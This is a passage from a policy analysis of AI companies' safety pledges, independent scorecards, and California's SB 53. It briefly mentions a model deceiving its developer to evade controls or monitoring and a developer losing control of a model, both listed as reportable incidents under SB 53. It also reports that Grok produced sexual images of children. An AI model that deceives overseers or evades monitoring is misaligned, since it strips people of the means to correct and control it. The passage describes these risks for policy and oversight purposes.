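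The Act allows fines of up to 3% of global turnover, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). For Meta, which had revenue of about $164.5 billion in 2024, that would be nearly $5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's SB 53. Refusing the code doesn't itself break the Act, so it doesn't trigger a fine. But the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount of a fine, and Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

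Meta could not block the code or force better terms by refusing to sign, because the code needed approval from the Commission and the member states, not from the companies. The Act's duties applied to every provider on the European market, whether or not it signed. Even a boycott by all the companies would not have stopped the rules, because the Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025.

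The EU system comes close to what supporters of SB 53 want from a law, because companies have the same duty whether or not they sign the code of practice. They can choose only how to prove that they comply. By contrast, no regulator can ask a company that stayed out of the Seoul commitments to do something equivalent.

The code may become the benchmark even for companies that rejected it. MLex reported that the Commission intended this. The suggested gap analysis points the same way, since a company cannot write one without going through the code measure by measure. A company that refuses to sign therefore probably has to justify each large departure from the code. It can still argue that a particular measure is unnecessary, an argument that a signatory has largely given up.

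The gap analysis is only a suggestion, and compliance is ultimately judged against the law. A company could instead rely on its own framework and on tests designed around its own products. If the Commission treated every departure from the code as a violation, it would in effect be enforcing a voluntary document, and Kaplan's complaint would become much stronger. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration has already accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

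### xAI's partial signature

xAI used the option that Meta passed over and signed only the safety and security chapter. In a public statement on 31 July 2025 it said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright part was an over-reach.

xAI signed the most demanding chapter of the pledge and skipped the two lighter ones, so its objection evidently did not concern the amount of work alone. The partial signature is weak evidence about whether xAI lags on severe risks, because the company accepted the measures that address them. It is better evidence about copyright, where xAI took a clear position and acted on it.

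Google signed all three chapters of the code, although it shared some of Meta's and xAI's complaints. When it announced that it would sign, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the code risked slowing AI in Europe, and raised concerns about departures from EU copyright law and the exposure of trade secrets.

### Mistral, Z.ai and the Chinese developers

Mistral AI and Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, each promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework, but neither had done so by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. This failure is better established than most claims about weak safety practice. It had few consequences for the companies, because the Seoul text has no procedure for dealing with a signatory that misses the deadline.

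Mistral also signed the entire EU code, which requires any signatory with a systemic-risk model to have a safety framework. Such a company must give its framework to the AI Office, but has to publish a summary only if that is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral may therefore have a framework that the public has not seen, even though it broke its promise to publish one.

Z.ai has no such second commitment, as it appears on neither of the Commission's lists from 2026. California's SB 53 may not cover the company either, although the law was written to enforce the promise Z.ai broke, which was to publish a framework. That duty begins at $500 million in revenue, and Z.ai reported about 312 million yuan for 2024, less than a tenth of that amount.

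DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of capable models that people can download and run anywhere, so their practices matter outside China. Neither company signed the EU code or the Seoul commitments. But in December 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, both were among seventeen Chinese companies that signed a domestic set of voluntary AI safety commitments resembling the Seoul text. They made these commitments to a Chinese industry body, so foreign governments are even less able to check them.

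The EU takes the same position on these companies as on Meta. If they place a general-purpose model on the European market, the Act applies and they must prove compliance without relying on the code. Enforcing this is harder against a company with few European staff or assets, particularly once copies of a model's weights are in circulation.

### The shrinking list of EU signatories

The list of signatories has shrunk since August 2025, when it started with 26 names, not counting xAI. A copy of the European Commission's page from April 2026 shows 28, and by September the Commission listed 21. Eight names disappeared between April and September: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One, AI Studio Delta, was new.

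Neither version of the page explains the departures. The eight may have withdrawn, as the rules allow. Or the Commission may have removed them, because signing is open only to providers of general-purpose models and companies that might become providers, and none of the eight is a well-known model developer. The September version, unlike the April one, mentions a taskforce of signatories with formal rules and a membership list. Setting up the taskforce could have prompted the Commission to check the list of signatories, though this is a guess.

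The cause of the drop hardly matters for the argument about laggards, since Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI appear on both versions of the list. The fall from 28 to 21 signatories is weak evidence of a retreat from safety commitments, because the count was always a poor measure of how much of the frontier the code covered. Meta's absence probably affects that coverage more than all eight departures combined.

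### Meta and American rules

Meta's refusal in Europe was consistent with its position in the United States, where it had warned against state AI laws and favoured federal legislation to block them. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, for up to 30 days before the models went to trusted partners, so that officials could look for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Meta was the only major American developer not to have agreed to such reviews. OpenAI and Anthropic already worked with the government on testing before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May to provide early access. Meta had not publicly confirmed its exchanges with the administration, so this account depends on the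 newspaper's reporting as of late June.

Three months later Meta was leading an industry pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor also checks it, and a committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

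Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traces the idea for the accord to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start'*, adds that he circulated the draft and that Politico's sources called him its chief architect. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed the accord, but neither company signed it, though both had accepted the EU code. Meta, which had declined the EU code, signed the accord.

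In July 2025 Meta complained of measures that went beyond the AI Act, and independent evaluation is the clearest of them. In September 2026 it proposed independent audits for the whole industry as the accord's third layer, which is hard to reconcile with a general objection to outside scrutiny. The two commitments differ in who can enforce them. Stan notes that the accord has no penalties and no timeline. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other".

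By the end of 2026, Meta had changed its position in one respect and was promoting specific safety controls for all frontier developers. According to Mascellino, the accord also says that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law. That statement does not commit anyone to supporting a particular bill, and it is not an endorsement of state laws like SB 53.

### The Paris Call

The companies split differently over the next pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Governments and companies signed it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and the smaller ones include Cohere, Hugging Face and Sakana AI. Government.nl's *Paris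 Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, lists three more governments, including Britain and Japan, but only nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. The declaration remained open to new endorsements, which would explain the extra governments but not the missing company.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Amazon and xAI are on neither list.

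Signatory developers committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to have mechanisms for shutting down any model operations they control, even during training and internal use. Their promise to support independent evaluation is much weaker, because it applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and must be consistent with existing practices, so a company could keep it by continuing as before. The text sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA criticised it as too weak.

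The Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits the Seoul commitments, among other efforts, with laying the groundwork for cooperation. Mistral thus signed a new declaration that builds on the pledge it had failed to keep, at least until that summer. The new declaration does not require signatories to fulfill their earlier commitments before signing.

The table compares the main companies' choices since 2024.

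| Company | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | One chapter | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
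| Z.ai | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four pledges. The accord was between the American president and American companies, so the absence of Mistral and the Chinese developers from it is weak evidence that they refuse commitments. Each of the other American companies declined at least one pledge, but no company held out every time. This is evidence against a stable split between responsible signatories and one or two permanent refusers. It also gives lawmakers a practical argument for a statute, under which a company's obligations would not depend on which host had invited it or whether it liked the wording at the time.

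### Why companies refuse

Kaplan's statement shows which reasons Meta was willing to defend in public, but not how much each one mattered inside the company or whether Meta left out others. Comparing Meta with its rivals helps, because a motive shared by several companies that signed cannot by itself explain why Meta refused.

Legal exposure is an explanation that fits what Kaplan said. A company that expects a dispute with the Commission may prefer not to give it a detailed list of promises. Meta had been through many such disputes, but so had Google, which has faced larger EU fines and still signed. Refusing to sign reduces the legal exposure created by such a list, but it exposes the company to more requests for information and model access.

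Meta's release of open-weight models may also have been a motive. In 2025 it was releasing the weights of its Llama models for others to download. A developer that does this cannot withdraw a model or watch how people use it, so safety measures that rely on control after release are harder to carry out. The Act also exempts free and open models from some documentation duties, which might make the transparency chapter less attractive. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) stresses that the licence must be genuinely free and open. It is doubtful that Llama's licence qualified, because it required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate one. The exemption also doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took more than 10^25 operations, the threshold above which the Act presumes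 such risk.

Mistral also publishes model weights and signed every chapter. Meta has become less open, although in August 2026 Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models and Meta released the small Muse Glimmer model. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) describes the model's licence as "permissive". *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) quotes the essay as calling the idea that safety requires extreme concentration of power "inherently problematic". But Constantin reports that Meta has kept its flagship closed, and that in October it had not said whether it would publish the weights of its newest model, Muse Wonder. If open weights had been the main obstacle to signing, that obstacle should have shrunk by then.

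The evidence that copyright was the motive is strongest for xAI, which cited it and signed the code without the copyright chapter. For Meta the evidence is circumstantial. Authors had sued the company in California for training on pirated copies of their books, and although a judge ruled for Meta in June 2025, he limited the decision to the authors in that case. Meta may not have wanted to make the code's promises on piracy sites and infringing outputs at that time. However, Anthropic faced a similar lawsuit that summer and signed the copyright chapter, and Meta could have signed the code without that chapter, as xAI did.

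Loyalty to the American administration is at best part of the reason Meta rejected the code as a whole. Kaplan's opening complaint was about Europe's direction, and Meta's public refusal supported the administration's criticism of EU rules. But the other large American developers signed under the same administration, and if the New York Times report is right, Meta was also resisting Washington's reviews a year later.

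A dislike of government oversight fits more of Meta's record than any of these explanations. Meta signed the White House pledge of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the accord it helped to write, all of which let the company judge its own compliance. It declined the EU code, which a regulator monitors, and reportedly held back from government reviews of its models. It also did not sign the Paris Call, which promises compliance with safety standards "under the oversight of" national authorities. But this interpretation rests on a handful of decisions, and Google, which accepted the EU code, did not sign the Paris Call either.

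The Commission has to review the code at least every two years, which will provide a better test of Meta's stated reason for not signing. If the Commission dropped the measures on outside evaluation, infringing outputs and complaints, and Meta still declined to sign, the objection Kaplan raised in 2025 would no longer explain the refusal.

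## Scored audits: do signatories behave better?

Meta's record of signing some pledges and refusing others is weak evidence of how carefully it builds its models. Several groups have scored AI companies' safety practices on public evidence, and comparing those scores with the lists of signatories is a better test of whether signing is a good guide to conduct. Among the leading companies, those that sign score well and those that refuse score badly, but this pattern does not hold among the companies below them.

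### The White House promises at the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen White House signatories on thirty indicators of how well they had kept their promises. A company passed an indicator only if it had published evidence of doing what the indicator described. The researchers ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis, and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, so the scores reflect that year. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

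The average score was 53%, so the typical signatory could point to public evidence for about half of what it had promised. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Meta and Amazon tied at 67%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

The averages for individual promises are harder to interpret. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models automatically got full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. Protecting model weights had the lowest average, 17%, and eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 23%, because one of its tables gives Palantir full marks while the text includes it among the eleven zeros. A company that scored zero may be protecting its weights but keeping the details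 secret, since publishing them could help attackers. Some signatories also barely develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

Whether the practices that lawmakers later required were already common depends heavily on which companies are counted. Seven of the sixteen signatories showed evidence of internal red-teaming, in which staff attack a model to find out how it can go wrong. Only five published safety evaluations of their flagship models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But if "leading developers" means those five and Microsoft, nearly all of them published evaluations.

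Those six companies were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, and they took the top six places. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten signatories. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fit the early signers' business practices better.

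These two patterns are hard to separate, because six of the seven July signers belonged to the forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the September group. One company is not enough to be sure, but Inflection's score suggests that signing early mattered less than traits the forum's members shared, such as size, money and large safety teams.

All sixteen companies had signed, so the study cannot show whether signatories behave better than companies that refuse. It also has no scores from before July 2023 to show whether the pledge changed anyone's conduct. Some companies' scores were 70 percentage points apart even though they had made the same pledge.

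### Delivery of the Seoul promise

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked the sixteen original Seoul signatories when their safety frameworks were due in February 2025. Most of them, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had missed at least one part of the promise, according to the press release *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025).

More signatories later published frameworks. METR counted twelve by December 2025, ten from the original sixteen Seoul signatories and two from the four companies that joined later. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed, had not published one.

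This is the best evidence that companies that sign tend to behave better, and the pledge probably caused some of the difference. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all released their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline. But Anthropic published its framework eight months before the Seoul summit, so signing cannot explain that decision. The pledge is also a weak guarantee, because eight of twenty companies had not fully kept it ten months after the deadline.

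Publishing a framework is also weak evidence of its quality. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, grades the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company defines the maximum risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths from a biological weapon. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% for a partial treatment and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

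The scores are low:

- Anthropic 34%
- OpenAI 33%
- G42 24%
- Meta 21%
- Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, 20%
- Microsoft and Amazon 18% each
- xAI and Nvidia 16% each
- Magic 11%
- Naver 10%
- Cohere 8%

SaferAI deliberately chose a benchmark that no AI company was likely to meet, so the gaps between companies are more informative than the percentages. G42's third place warrants some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

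Meta, which refused to sign the EU code, scored one to three points above Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all signed it. Differences that small mean little when graders must decide whether a passage is "partially" or "moderately" adequate. Still, the scores give no reason to think that Meta's written commitments were weaker than the three signatories'.

The study also shows how far common practice falls short of best practice. A company that copied all its peers' best provisions would score three times the median overall. The gap was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, where the best existing provisions would earn 75% and the median was 20%. Only Anthropic described something close to an executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. A law that made the typical framework binding would therefore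 leave out most of what the more careful companies had shown to be possible.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent, and it includes companies that refused to sign. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Its staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero. Each area's score is the average of its reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six area scores. The index was still the latest edition on the institute's website in early December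 2026.

No company scored higher than a C+. The table compares the overall scores with the Index's record of three voluntary schemes. Under the third, the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, companies fill in a long questionnaire on their safety practices, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

| Company | Index score | EU code | Seoul commitments | G7 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Signed | Signed, framework published | Submitted |
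| OpenAI | 2.28 | Signed | Signed, framework published | Submitted |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Signed | Signed, framework published | Submitted |
| Meta | 1.32 | Declined | Signed, framework published | None |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Not signed | Signed, no framework | None (outside the G7) |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | Not signed | Not signed | None (outside the G7) |
| xAI | 0.65 | One chapter | Signed, framework published | None |
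| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Not signed | Not signed | None (outside the G7) |
| Mistral AI | 0.33 | Signed | Signed, no framework | None |

The three companies that joined all three schemes have the three highest scores. Among the other companies, signing does not go with a higher score. Meta ranks fourth despite refusing the EU code, and Mistral ranks last despite signing every chapter of it. Z.ai and Mistral signed at Seoul but published no framework, and they average 0.61, slightly less than the 0.67 average for Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed.

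Companies loosened their promises despite high scores and signatures. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development.

### What nine companies can show

The four companies that signed the whole EU code average 1.82 on the Index, and the other five average 0.84. Of the 126 ways to choose four companies out of the nine, only six, including the actual one, give an average of 1.82 or more. By this rough test, a gap at least this large in the signatories' favour would appear about 5% of the time if signatures had nothing to do with scores.

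This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all six of those combinations contain Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The result shows only that the three leaders signed. The only other signatory, Mistral, scored lower than all five companies that did not sign in full.

The main counterexample, Mistral, is just as fragile, because it is a single company. The institute chose companies mainly for the capability of their models, but it also wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia, and Mistral is the only European company in the Index. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), did not include Mistral, and in it every company that had signed the whole code outscored every company that had not. Microsoft and Amazon also signed the code but are missing from both editions, and adding them could strengthen or weaken the pattern.

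The comparison is also slightly circular, since participation in each of the three schemes is an indicator in the Index. The effect is probably small, because these are three of the ten indicators on information sharing, which is one of six areas. If reviewers gave all ten equal weight, joining every scheme would add at most about 0.2 points to a company's overall score, and Google DeepMind leads Meta by 0.69.

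A stricter check is to leave out the whole area and average the letter grades in the other five. This gives roughly 2.4 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI, 1.8 for Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and zero for Mistral. Only Z.ai and Alibaba change places in the ranking. The grades on safety frameworks also include some credit for signing, but the top four and Mistral keep their ranks when that area is removed too.

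Grades for current harms depend less on companies' own publications, because they draw partly on outside model tests and reported incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead here too. But Z.ai and Alibaba, which did not sign the EU code, each get a C-, ahead of Meta's D-. The only two companies to fail are Mistral, which signed the whole code, and xAI, which signed the code's safety chapter. The reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. Signing a chapter about catastrophic risk is weak evidence of how well a company controls more ordinary harms.

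A company that joins every scheme is likely to be one of the more careful ones, but a single signature or refusal reveals little. Nine companies are too few to estimate how much any one scheme matters.

### Silence and hidden practice

These studies all give little or no credit for practices a company doesn't disclose. Grossman and Milgrom predicted that buyers would treat silence as bad news, and the scorers do much the same. This rewards openness, which was one aim of the pledges, but it also means that a careful, secretive company can score below a careless one that publishes more.

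Disclosure may matter a good deal to a company's score on the Index. The five companies that returned the survey behind it, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, also have the five highest scores. Responding counts as an indicator in the Index, and the answers give reviewers more to credit. Meta, for instance, described its Seoul framework as substantially implemented. xAI, which had answered for every earlier edition, did not respond this time and fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing response probably explains only part of the fall, since the reviewers also found "gaping holes" in its testing for dangerous capabilities.

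Location also affects disclosure. The Future of Life Institute notes that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they deal with regulators in other ways. They must already follow binding rules, such as those on security assessments and content labels. Alibaba's missing signature is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than an American company's would be.

Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A draft of the framework included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattack skills in July 2025, and the final version, published that August, no longer contained any of the specific thresholds. A study that graded only the final version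 would miss that they were removed after Grok 4 had exceeded some of them.

The promises a company keeps may still be weak. Under SaferAI's criteria, a framework gets credit for having thresholds, but a company could set those thresholds so high that a model would be dangerous long before it reached them. Checking for that requires access to internal tests and documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous third-party assessment of companies' safety and security practices, which could provide that access.

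Testing the models themselves is another way around the problem. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker, released in December 2026, that compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The differences were large, and open-weight models did worst. Such tests do not depend on what a company discloses, but they cannot show whether it would hold back a dangerous model.

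### Indicators and reviewers

The choice of what to measure can change a company's rank. The table compares the three sets of scores, which use different scales.

| Company | White House promises, 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not assessed |
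| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not assessed |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | None published | 0.33 |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places on all three scorecards. Google is well ahead of Meta on the White House promises and the Index but just behind it on frameworks. A fourth scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

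SaferAI attributes its unusual result to the wording of the two frameworks. Meta's describes concrete threat scenarios, such as an AI system carrying out an entire attack on a well-defended corporate network, and commits in more detail to monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other scorecards also count safety research and model cards, where Google does better. Both rankings can be right, because a company can make weak promises and still do a good deal of safety work. But the wording matters more when a law enforces written frameworks.

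The agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share material. The Index bases its indicators for safety frameworks on SaferAI's, and SaferAI supplied the evidence for them, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading.

Those reviewers have a lot of freedom because the Index sets no fixed weights within an area. One expert can give most weight to outside testing and another to bug bounties. The Index also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how far the reviewers disagreed. Wang and colleagues used yes-or-no questions, which left less to opinion, but they still disagreed at first on about a quarter of their scores. They also decided to credit any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety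 groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

Views on regulation can also affect grades. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, and the Index scores companies on their engagement with safety legislation. It also records whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Both are reasonable criteria, but a company could do badly on them because it disagrees with a policy rather than because it tests its models carelessly. These criteria probably have little effect on the ranking, because both belong to the information-sharing area, and removing that area hardly changes the order.

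### Careful companies may sign more readily

Even perfect scoring wouldn't explain why signatories do better. Signing is easier for a company that already tests its models and publishes the results than for one that does neither and would have to change its practices or risk embarrassment.

Companies that signed the whole EU code outscore the rest by 0.98 on the Index, but a gap that size could appear even if signing had no effect. Suppose that, whatever they signed, four careful companies would score 2 and five careless ones would score 1. If only the careful companies signed, signatories would outscore the others by a full point.

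Selection can also make signing look less useful than it is. A company with a poor reputation may sign to improve it, particularly when nobody will check compliance, and a cautious company may refuse a promise that it takes seriously but doubts it can keep. Mistral has signed commitments and scored low, which fits the first possibility, but there is no direct evidence of its motives.

A company's size and general attitude vary less over time than they do between companies, so it helps to compare the same company's scores across editions. Meta, which had refused the EU code, was the only company whose score rose between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, from 1.10 to 1.32. xAI, which had signed the code's safety chapter in July 2025, saw its score fall from 1.17 to 0.65. Neither change suggests that signing improves conduct.

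This comparison is also weak. The institute added two indicators and a reviewer between the editions, and xAI stopped answering the survey. The changes in rank also exaggerate how much the scores moved, since only 0.07 points had separated fourth place from sixth in December. The evidence for the July edition ended two months before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties for these models, so the scores cover a period when signatories risked little by breaking the code.

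The Seoul deadline provides a better before-and-after comparison, because several companies that had no framework published one in the month it was due. The same may not hold for promises that are harder to check.

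## Legal texts: what the laws require, compared with what companies already did

SB 53 turns the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework into a legal duty and adds several other duties. When Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, most of the documents it requires were already common among leading developers, but the reports to the state and the fines were new to all of them.

### What SB 53 requires

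The enrolled text of SB 53 creates two tiers of company. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started training a model above the 10^26 threshold. A "large frontier developer" also exceeds the revenue threshold.

| Subject | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Transparency report for each new frontier model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
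| Risks from internal use | No duty | Send summaries to the state, by default every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days |
| False statements | No misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Also no misleading claims about following its framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff, and notice of their rights | Also an anonymous internal channel |
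| Civil penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm from bad medical advice would fall outside the definition, regardless of how many people it affected.

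A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten topics. These include how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

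The law counts four events as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

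A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Only the attorney general can seek a fine, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a banned statement. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a company skipped a promised test on five models, a court would have to decide whether it had committed one violation or five.

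Smaller frontier developers have duties under the law, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that released a model without a transparency report would break the law but could not be fined under that clause. Its safety staff could still sue if it retaliated against them.

### Four companies before the law

The table compares the main clauses with what four companies had made public by September 2025, before any of them had much reason to adapt to the law. Each cell gives the company's practice, then the added duty, which is the part of the requirement that went beyond that practice. SB 53 probably did not cover Mistral, so its column shows what the law would have added if it had applied.

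| Clause | Anthropic | Meta | xAI | Mistral AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Published since 2023. Added: little | Published since February 2025. Added: loss of control, internal use | Final version published in August 2025. Added: mainly internal use | None public. Added: the whole document |
| Follow the framework | Voluntary. Added: fines | Voluntary. Added: fines | Voluntary. Added: fines | No public framework. Added: the duty and fines |
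| Publish basic facts with each new model | Did so. Added: nothing | Did so. Added: nothing | Weeks late for Grok 4. Added: a deadline | Mostly did so. Added: little |
| Summarise catastrophic-risk tests at release | Detailed. Added: little | Brief. Added: some detail | Late and brief for Grok 4. Added: a deadline, some detail | None public. Added: the summaries |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk to California | No such reports. Added: all of it | No such reports. Added: all of it |
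| Report critical incidents to California | Similar duty in the EU only. Added: reports to the state | Similar duty in the EU only. Added: reports to the state | Similar EU duty for any systemic-risk model. Added: reports to the state |
| Anonymous channel for safety staff | Had a channel. Added: monthly updates, reports to directors | Full policy not public. Added: possibly all of it | Full policy not public. Added: possibly all of it |
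| No misleading claims about catastrophic risk | General laws on deception. Added: a specific ban | General laws on deception. Added: a specific ban |

The laws require companies to publish a framework and basic facts about each model, which was already common practice. Anthropic, Meta and xAI all did both, although xAI published the facts about Grok 4 late. Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so Meta would have had to add the risk of a model escaping human control.

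Fewer companies summarised their risk tests. Only three of seven reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to biological or cyber terrorism, according to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, as cited by CSIS. Anthropic was one of the three, and Meta and xAI were not. The clause requiring summaries may still change little, because a large developer must summarise the assessments its own framework calls for, and the law sets no minimum for how thorough they must be.

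Mistral is the only company in the table with no public framework, and SB 53 probably did not cover it. For the other three, the law mostly attached penalties and deadlines to documents that already existed. This fits better with the argument that the law stops companies from abandoning a practice than with the argument that it makes laggards adopt one.

### Duties that were new even for the leaders

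Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, described "significant new disclosure, reporting, and transparency obligations". The description is accurate for several clauses, though it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the law only wrote down what companies already did.

The summaries of risk from internal use are the clearest example. A company may use its most capable model for months before releasing it, and a model that writes the company's code could do harm without reaching a customer. Before SB 53, no American law required developers to tell a government about such risks. But the duty covers "any assessment" of these risks, so a company that made none would have nothing to send unless it had promised one in its framework. The company can also propose another reasonable schedule instead of reporting every three months.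 The public won't see the summaries, because the law exempts them from California's public records act.

Incident reporting was new in the United States, but the EU's AI Act had required reports of serious incidents since August 2025. Anthropic, Meta and xAI therefore already needed a procedure for deciding which events to report. California's list of reportable events is much shorter than the EU's, so complying with it probably adds little work.

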